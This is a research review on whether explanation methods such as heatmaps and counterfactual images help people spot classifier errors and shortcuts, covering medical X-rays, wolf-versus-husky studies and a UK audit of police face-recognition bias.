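Someone guessing would be wrong half the time. Grad-CAM users made the best estimates, but satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so ratings would not have shown this. Judged by the mathematical metrics, Guided Backpropagation would have looked best, yet its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

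Kares and colleagues also checked whether better scores on each metric were associated with better human estimates. For one metric, based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels, they were for two of the three methods. But better scores on two other metrics meant to measure faithfulness were associated with worse estimates, each for one method. Developers therefore cannot rely on such scores instead of testing explanations with people. The experiment can rank the three methods, but it cannot show that any of them was better than no heatmap, because every participant saw heatmaps.

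### Errors in an unfamiliar subject

People find a wrong prediction much more easily when they know the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a classifier's predictions for handwritten digits. Half of the digits were familiar numerals such as 1, 3 and 4, and half were in Kannada, an Indian script that the researchers expected participants not to know. Each prediction came with the three most similar training examples as an explanation. The classifier misclassified 43% of the digits in the test.

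When participants gave a definite answer, they recognised nearly all of the classifier's correct readings of familiar digits and 90% of its correct readings of unfamiliar Kannada digits. They caught 77% of the misread familiar digits but only 43% of the misread Kannada ones, so they accepted more Kannada errors than they caught. They could see that a handwritten symbol resembled the three examples, but they did not know how much a Kannada digit can vary before it becomes a different one.

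Participants' ratings showed little sign of the problem. They rated the explanations for misread Kannada digits 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, and their trust in the system did not differ significantly between the two scripts. The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that similar examples did not make up for missing knowledge, but it cannot show whether the examples made matters worse. In an earlier experiment that Ford and Keane describe, which used familiar digits, people who saw similar examples still recognised the errors but judged them less severely than people who saw no explanations.

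A patient looking at an X-ray with an explanation of the classifier's prediction is in the same position as the Kannada readers. The patient can see that a shadow is highlighted but can't tell, as a doctor might, that it is harmless.

### Written reasons without the picture

Blind people use vision-language models to learn what is in a photograph, but they can't check a model's explanation against the photograph itself. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) imitated this situation by showing online participants a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and asking whether the answer was correct. The study also tested whether a quality score next to the explanation would help.

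One of their scores, Visual Fidelity, is the share of an explanation's checkable claims that the image confirms. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", and a vision-language model answers them from the picture:

Visual Fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

Despite its name, this score measures whether an explanation is true of the picture, not whether it is faithful to what the model computed.

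The other score, Contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out the alternatives. Another model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each possible answer, and the score is the chosen answer's share of the total. In one example, a model was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon", citing a clock and the shadows, but the right answer was "afternoon". Only half of the explanation's claims were confirmed, which gave a first score of 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, which gave a Contrastiveness of 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, low enough to clearly warn users about an explanation that sounds sensible.

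On a set of questions that require everyday knowledge, showing this combined score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. It also reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Showing Visual Fidelity or Contrastiveness alone reduced this rate by only about 2 to 4 points. These figures exclude cases where participants said they were unsure.

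The improvement came from the score, not from people reading the explanation better. When He and colleagues kept the numbers but relabelled them as plain "AI confidence", people did about equally well. Across the different scores, the match between the numbers and the model's actual reliability accounted for about 60% of the variation in participants' accuracy. An ordinary confidence figure might therefore help as much if it were equally reliable, although the new scores beat the standard ones on complex reasoning tasks.

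The scores have weaknesses. People may come to rely on the output of the checker, GPT-4o by default, as uncritically as they relied on the explanation. On photographs that blind people took, the combined score did not separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones, which He and colleagues blame mainly on an answer key that rejected valid answers. They leave tests with blind and low-vision users to future work.

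He and colleagues tested the scores on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o. Newer models had overtaken all three by late 2026. A model that makes fewer mistakes leaves less room for improvement, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, so the 11-point gain may not carry over. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) describes vision-language models that still explain wrong answers as if they had seen the evidence for them. Given a misleading hint about the colour of a shape, a model could choose the wrong colour and never mention the hint. The paper examined the models' explanations, but not how readers respond to them.

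### When explanations help

The best-known favourable result comes from a 2022 trial in *GANterfactual*. In it, 118 online workers, only eight with any reported experience in health care, predicted whether a classifier would find pneumonia in chest X-rays. One group saw counterfactual images, another saw LIME explanations, and a third saw explanations from layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants moved a slider to blend the X-ray into its explanation, and after each of the 12 predictions they learned what the classifier had decided. The classifier was wrong on half the images.

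On average, the counterfactual group scored about one and a half standard deviations higher than the two heatmap groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the counterfactual group would have beaten roughly 93% of the people who saw heatmaps. The group was also more satisfied, and it was more confident only in the predictions it got right. People who saw LIME trusted the system almost as much as the counterfactual group did, even though they were much worse at predicting it.

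Part of this advantage may come from the form of the task. A counterfactual image always moves towards the other label. If the slider makes cloudy lungs clearer, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia", and a participant can work this out without knowing why it made that prediction. A heatmap gives no such clue, because it highlights much the same area whether the lungs are cloudy or clear.

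But the participants seem to have learned something about the reasons for the predictions too. When they later described in their own words what the classifier relied on, the counterfactual group more often identified the cloudiness of the lungs. Many in the heatmap groups mentioned the abdomen, the spine or other places the colours happened to cover. This is good evidence that altered images can teach non-experts what a classifier responds to, at least when there are only two labels and the images differ in texture. It does not show that non-experts can tell when the classifier is wrong, because the task was to predict its output, not the correct diagnosis.

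Some explanations do help people find errors. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about documents and highlights the regions it used. Participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones, and could often work out the correct answer from the highlighted regions alone. This kind of explanation suits documents because the highlighted text is itself the evidence. If the question asks for the total on an invoice and the model highlights the date, anyone who can read will notice. With a photo of a bird, people need to know about birds to judge whether a highlighted patch of feathers supports the prediction.

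This difference accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 experiments with heatmaps and found some benefits, many null results and some harm. It cites earlier work suggesting that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify a prediction. English speakers could verify readings of ordinary digits but not of Kannada ones. Participants in the study by He and colleagues could not verify any predictions themselves, and they improved when a second model checked the predictions for them.

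Whether heatmaps help also depends on the task. In the 68 experiments, when people had to judge the model, heatmaps usually helped only with its wrong predictions, for example by showing that it had relied on the background. When people had to judge the image with the model's help, heatmaps usually helped only if the prediction was right. The same heatmap may therefore help an engineer find faults without protecting a user from a wrong label. The choice of heatmap method made surprisingly little difference.

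Whether an explanation appears to work can also depend on the comparison group. Counterfactual images beat two kinds of heatmap, but the trial had no group that saw the X-rays alone. In the age-guessing study, participants with the model's own heatmap were two years more accurate than people working unaided. Chu and colleagues also tested the prediction without a heatmap, and the gain looks less impressive against that comparison.

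Doctors show a similar pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies, most of them with small groups of clinicians. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those found that they did. Both used explanations designed to make clinicians weigh alternatives, and one of them presented evidence for and against a diagnosis.

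## Do explanations reveal that a model is biased?

Explanations sometimes reveal a shortcut, and researchers have used them to catch classifiers relying on snow or on marks in the corners of X-rays. In controlled tests, explanations help most when the viewer already suspects the cue, the cue occupies a separate part of the image, and the viewer can compare the model with a fair one. Differences in error rates between groups are harder to detect because they may not show up in any single explanation.

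Ordinary testing often misses shortcuts too. Engineers usually test a classifier on images set aside from the same collection as its training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that these images often contain the same shortcut, so accuracy stays high. For example, if every wolf in the collection stands in snow, a classifier can score well by detecting snow instead of wolves.

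### The wolf in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a biased classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

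| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions favoured it. Both errors suggested that the classifier was relying on snow, and nearly half of the students had thought of this before they saw any explanation. Seeing the same ten photographs a second time may also have helped. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so we can't tell from this experiment whether LIME would have lowered trust in that too.

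In another experiment in the same paper, online workers without machine-learning expertise compared explanations of two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One classifier scored 94.0% on the usual test but only 57.3% on new web pages, because it relied on things like authors' names. The other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The workers were good at picking the second classifier, even though it scored lower on the usual test. However, these explanations identified the cue in words, which a heatmap cannot do.

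### Marks outside the lungs

Chest X-rays provide the most serious examples. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from three US hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network could therefore predict pneumonia well just by recognising the hospital.

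The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two sites. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The heatmaps show that the token could serve as a shortcut, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used it, because they explain a different network.

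Changing the training data gave better evidence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a pneumonia network scored 0.739 on X-rays from its two training hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.732 at a third hospital when pneumonia was equally common at the first two. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's training patients had pneumonia and only 0.1% of the NIH's did, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 at the third. The network had learned to use the difference between the two training hospitals to predict pneumonia, which didn't help elsewhere.

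Removing the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The network divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers had adjusted the individual heatmaps to show only the most influential regions, so a viewer would have noticed the token and missed the rest. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error. The researchers learned only later, after looking through the images by hand, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency images had reversed colours.

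DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used heatmaps to examine models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays. They copied the design of published detectors, which were trained on positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

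The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the markers for the patient's left and right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. To check whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose or fell depending on which marker the image had. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

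The best argument for using explanations to find shortcuts is probably that a test at another hospital can show that a model fails, but not why. Such a test can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as relying on a patient's sex if the disease is more common in men at both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to apply explanation methods before a model enters clinical use.

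But the team first suspected shortcuts because of how the datasets had been assembled, not because of the heatmaps, according to an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). A patient usually has just one or two X-rays, and Janizek also warned that a model may appear to behave well on a handful, with problems becoming clear only over many.

Later heatmaps were no easier to read. In the 2024 study *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps for correct COVID-19 predictions highlighted the lower lungs together with wires, tubes and written annotations. The model may have used the tubes as a sign of serious illness, or it may have used the lung tissue around them. The researchers said only that the model might be relying on shortcuts. To find out whether it was, someone would have to edit the images, as DeGrave and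 colleagues did.

### Snow, leaves and foxes

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) repeated the wolf experiment with proper comparison groups and added two other tasks. They recruited 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied 15 photographs with the classifier's predictions, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs shown without any explanation.

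Some participants saw no heatmaps while they studied. Others saw uninformative ones, which marked whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of the classifier. The remaining groups each saw one of six kinds of real heatmap. The table gives some groups' share of correct predictions after the last round.

| | Wolf or husky | Two plant families, from leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
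| Uninformative heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Over the three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for the wolf classifier. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves. None of the methods helped with the foxes, for which the researchers had chosen two species that a standard network often confused.

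Colin and colleagues looked for the reason and found that the fox heatmaps were about as faithful, by a common measure, as those for the other tasks, and no more complicated. But the regions they highlighted looked more alike. In the wolf task, the heatmaps highlighted snow in one photograph and grass in another, which are easy to tell apart. In the fox task, they might highlight an ear in both, and the viewer would still not know what about the ear mattered. Heatmaps helped less across the three tasks as the highlighted regions became more alike, but three tasks are too few to prove that the similarity was the reason.

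The wolf result confirms that heatmaps can help non-experts learn which shortcut a classifier uses when that shortcut is in a separate part of the image. It does not show that they would object to the shortcut, because participants only had to predict the classifier's answers.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people would reject a model that relied on a shortcut. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them that the model might rely on misleading cues.

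Participants saw predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training photographs that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
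| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential photographs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the shortcut. This slightly understates the effect of heatmaps and TCAV scores, which seem to have made people more cautious even without a warning. Those people rated the shortcut model 3, compared with 4 among people who saw only predictions. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a neutral rating would not keep a faulty model out of a hospital. The influential photographs did not help participants tell the two models apart.

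The researchers also tested the explanations without human judges. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the planted cue. A score of 1 meant a perfect match. Four gradient-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on hand X-rays with the tag, but between 0.13 and 0.21 with the blurred background. TCAV was also poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested specifically for it.

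A heatmap can highlight the tag only if someone chooses an X-ray that has one, even if the model would change its answer as soon as a tag appeared. TCAV has a similar limit, because the scores for ordinary concepts did not show that an untested concept mattered. With either method, someone has to suspect the tag before the explanation can confirm that the model relies on it.

Some newer methods try to suggest the cue, so that nobody has to guess it beforehand. *DEXTER* (2025) uses an image generator to produce pictures that strongly activate a given label, then describes them in words. For the label "dog sled", none of the five most important features it found in one classifier included a sled, which is a useful lead. The 100 people in its user study rated how well the pictures matched what the classifier attended to, so the study does not show whether such pictures would lead people to notice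 a shortcut and reject the model.

### Looking at the predictions instead

Explanations should also do better than the simpler method of looking at many images alongside the model's answers. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, using computer-generated animals built from eight blocks. "Peeky" had one pair of legs pulled inwards and "Stretchy" had them pushed outwards. When the legs were in between, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so the classifier learned to use colour as well. It also used the shape of the blocks, to a lesser extent.

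After watching training videos, 240 people judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings or copying, which left 192. One group saw 50 images in columns, sorted from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy", with no explanation. The second saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed from one type into the other. The third saw concepts that software had discovered, each shown as a row of images with highlighted regions.

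| Correct answers | Sorted predictions | Counterfactual images | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

People would have scored 50% by guessing, so the concepts misled them. The highlighting usually covered the whole animal, so it didn't distinguish colour, shape and posture. One participant reasoned that a row with a highlighted animal could be about any of the three.

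The counterfactual images were not significantly better overall than the sorted predictions. They made the colour shortcut easier to find, because people could see the colour change along with the model's prediction. But they also changed the background about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, and 12 participants took this to mean that the background mattered.

Some mistakes came from how people reasoned about evidence. Several participants saw blue animals of both types and concluded that colour could not be relevant, and most of them missed the colour shortcut. Participants who thought in terms of tendencies, such as Peekies being blue more often, did better. Real shortcuts are usually tendencies too, so one correctly labelled husky in the snow does not show that the classifier ignores snow.

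Sixt and colleagues also found in pilot studies that people would call a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. This makes the ratings that Adebayo and colleagues collected harder to interpret, since some people who gave the shortcut model a 3 may have noticed the shortcut and not minded it much.

### Suspicious maps from fair models

An explanation can also make an unbiased model look biased. For *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five versions of a network to tell doctors from nurses. In the training images, they varied the share of men among the doctors and used the same share of women among the nurses. They examined 200 Grad-CAM heatmaps from each version, 50 for each combination of job and gender, and counted a heatmap as suspicious if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear associated with one gender.

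| Men among the training doctors | Average accuracy gap between men and women (points) | Suspicious heatmaps out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.4 | 38 |
| 75% | 3.7 | 40 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 32 |
| 25% | 9.2 | 36 |
| 0% | 25.9 | 38 |

The balanced model had almost no group disparity, yet it produced nearly as many suspicious heatmaps as the most lopsided models. An auditor who examined only the balanced model and found 32 heatmaps centred on faces and hair could easily have called it sexist. Selvaraju and colleagues reached that conclusion about their own doctor-and-nurse network, but they had other evidence besides heatmaps.

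TCAV distinguished the balanced model more clearly. The difference between its scores for "man" and "woman" was 6.5 points for the balanced model and 44.0 for the one trained only on male doctors. But the difference was 37.5 for the model trained on 75% men, whose accuracy gap was just 3.7 points, so the scores did not show how serious the disparity was. The photographs used to define "man" and "woman" also showed mostly white people, so a test meant to be about gender also involved race.

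Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps can falsely suggest that a model relies on a shortcut. They added a tag to dog photographs and scored the heatmaps by how closely they matched one that marked only the tag. Scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for a model that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for a model that ignored it. Perhaps the tag's sharp edges produced strong gradients whether or not the model used it. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted would have had little reason to prefer one model to the other.

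Comparing the model with one known to be fair would help separate real warnings from this background noise. Tong and Kagal make the same point, but add that such a model is usually unavailable in practice. A company that had one could use it instead.

### A disparity that no single heatmap shows

A heatmap may accurately show which parts of an image a model used and still give no sign that the model makes more errors for one group than another. Suppose a face matcher runs 1,000 searches for men and 1,000 for women, and returns the wrong person in 10 of the men's searches and 50 of the women's. If it compares eyes and noses in every search, accurate heatmaps will highlight those features for wrongly matched men and women alike. The women's error rate is five times the men's, but none of the heatmaps for the 60 errors shows this, so finding it requires counting the errors for each group.

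A face-recognition network can look at the same parts of every face and still wrongly match different women more often than different men. This can happen because it gives different women's faces more similar lists of numbers than it gives different men's faces, so more pairs of women pass the threshold for a match.

Sometimes the cause of a disparity isn't in any particular part of an image. In *Frequency Matters* (2025), Huber, Boutros and Damer searched image frequencies, which separate fine detail from broad areas of light and dark, for the causes of demographic differences in face recognition. In medicine, *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (2025) notes that networks can detect a patient's race from several kinds of scan. A heatmap centred on the lungs would look medically sensible even if the network were detecting race there.

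In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognise a biased face-recognition model from its heatmaps. They trained a fair model on a balanced set of synthetic faces. They also trained two biased models, one on a set that showed dark-skinned faces only from the front and the other on a set that showed light-skinned faces only from the front. The researchers computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, and forty people each made 32 comparisons between heatmaps from different models.

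Participants chose the fair model 52.8% of the time when the alternative was trained on dark-skinned faces in a restricted set of poses, which was not significantly different from guessing. When the light-skinned faces were restricted instead, they chose the biased model 58.1% of the time. Their confidence did not consistently reflect which model was fair. Comparison with a fair model was not enough to reveal the bias here, probably because the bias lay in which poses were missing from the training images, and no part of a face corresponds to a missing pose.

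The evidence for the 58.1% preference for the biased model may be weaker than the p-value of 0.005 suggests. The binomial test treats all the choices as independent, but they came from only 40 people, who each made many of them. The finding that people failed to recognise the fair model is safer to rely on.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment on features of explanations that designers can adjust to influence trust. According to the title, these features increased people's support for discriminatory models. The researchers looked at whether participants noticed discrimination by race or gender, which is more relevant than whether they liked the explanation.

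### When doctors get biased advice

In practice, people usually encounter a biased model when it gives them advice on some other task, and nobody asks them to inspect it. A randomised trial tested whether heatmaps would keep people from being misled by such a model. It ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with 457 clinicians (hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

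Each clinician first assessed two patients without a model, then six with one. For three of the six, the model's predictions were systematically biased. About half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the predictions, and the rest saw only the predictions. Without a model, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time.

| Change from 73.0% (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
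|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may still have had an effect. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points less accurate than with no model.

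## How is hidden bias found when explanations miss it?

A group audit looks for bias by comparing a model's error rates for different groups of people. Auditors run the model on many cases whose right answers they already know, so they don't need a heatmap or any other explanation of how it works. In the UK, such an audit found a large disparity between groups in software that police had used for years to identify suspects.

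### The Police National Database

Police can compare a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Police take these photographs of people they detain. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, says in its *Summary* (2025) of the audit that forces run about 25,000 such searches a month with software from the company Cognitec. The Home Office also says a trained operator and an investigator must both check any match and look for other evidence before acting on it.

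The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the audit. The laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies that supply actors and extras. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and White). The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in a further 3,914, where any candidate the software returned was therefore wrong.

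With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. One of the three failures involved a White woman, one a Black woman and one a Black man. An auditor who stopped there would have found no disparity. But without a threshold, the software also returns candidates when the person isn't in the database, so the laboratory measured how often that happened at different thresholds:

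false positive identification rate = searches that return at least one candidate / all searches for people not in the database

The table gives the results at a threshold of 0.8.

| Person in the picture | False positive identification rate | Searches with a wrong candidate, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 4 |

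The figure for all Black volunteers combines two very different rates. The rate for Asian men was 5.3%, and an audit by ethnicity alone would have wrongly suggested that Black men faced a higher one.

These errors can harm people whose custody photographs are in the database, because a false match may make them suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. They do not harm the person in the picture, since they point the police towards somebody else. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk.

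The sizes of these gaps are less certain than they look in the table. The rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The standard error for White volunteers is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if one person accounted for all their false positives. The journalists Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Black women had almost 100 times as many false positives as white women at some settings. That ratio could easily be far off, but the disparity is very unlikely to be due to chance.

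Police searches also differ from the test. Most of the volunteers' photographs were sharp and well framed, while CCTV pictures often aren't. The police database is also about 100 times larger than the test's, and every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. So although the audit shows that the software treats groups differently, it doesn't show how often police searches produce a wrong candidate.

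### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold removes false positives, but it also removes some correct matches.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, everyone | False positives, White | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
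| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At 0.9 the false positives vanished, but a different disparity appeared. The software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers (83% of the Black men). A missed match may spare a guilty person, but it can also leave a victim's case unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use. According to the Home Office's summary, the rate of correct matches is over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, the rate reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, so the rates in the lower rows may be closer to police practice than those in the upper ones.

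Who police search for also affects who ends up on the list of candidates. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7, as if the pictures followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. The first column below comes from the arrest numbers it used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
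| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

If police had instead searched for equal numbers of people from each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and White men 4%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people whose pictures police submit can matter more than the algorithm's bias. This calculation still used the evenly balanced test database, so the real proportions will differ.

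### What happened after the test

Police have been able to search the database by face since 2014, according to Wilding and Boffey, though the Home Office says 2013. Home Office tests after a 2021 upgrade found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men.

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. In documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold had also significantly reduced the bias.

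That is 420 fewer searches with a possible lead for every 1,000 run. The published figures don't show how many of those leads pointed to the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and fewer than 2% of the correct matches. Blurred pictures probably give lower scores even for true matches, so the police may have lost a larger share of correct leads. They could have found out by following up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed.

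The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs first heard about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of it only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By then, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

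The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use face searches, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Some investigators had not known that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the *Guardian*. Some had acted on possible matches without enough further checks. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

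These findings weaken the Home Office's main defence, that human checks stop the algorithm's bias from influencing investigations. The people doing these checks also have many candidates to review. UK police ran 291,341 searches of this kind in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

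The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the company Idemia. The laboratory tested it too, and a second Home Office *Summary* (2025) says it can be highly accurate at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office planned to try it in police work in early 2026, but it is unclear whether it has replaced the old algorithm. The inspectorate's report still described the algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests the old one was in use during the inspection.

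### What a group audit needs

Group audits can find bias without anyone knowing why a system fails. The best-known is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

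An audit requires labels for the groups it compares. The National Physical Laboratory used its volunteers' self-reported ethnicity, but many companies hold no such data, and collecting it raises privacy problems. The choice of groups also limits what an audit can find. The laboratory's ethnic comparison left out the 24 volunteers in the "mixed and other" category, so its results don't cover people of mixed ethnicity.

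Measuring how often rare errors occur takes many test cases. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9 produced no false positives, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.08%. For Black women, with roughly 590 searches, the limit is about 0.5%. The real limits are higher because each volunteer appeared in about ten searches, so the searches were not independent.

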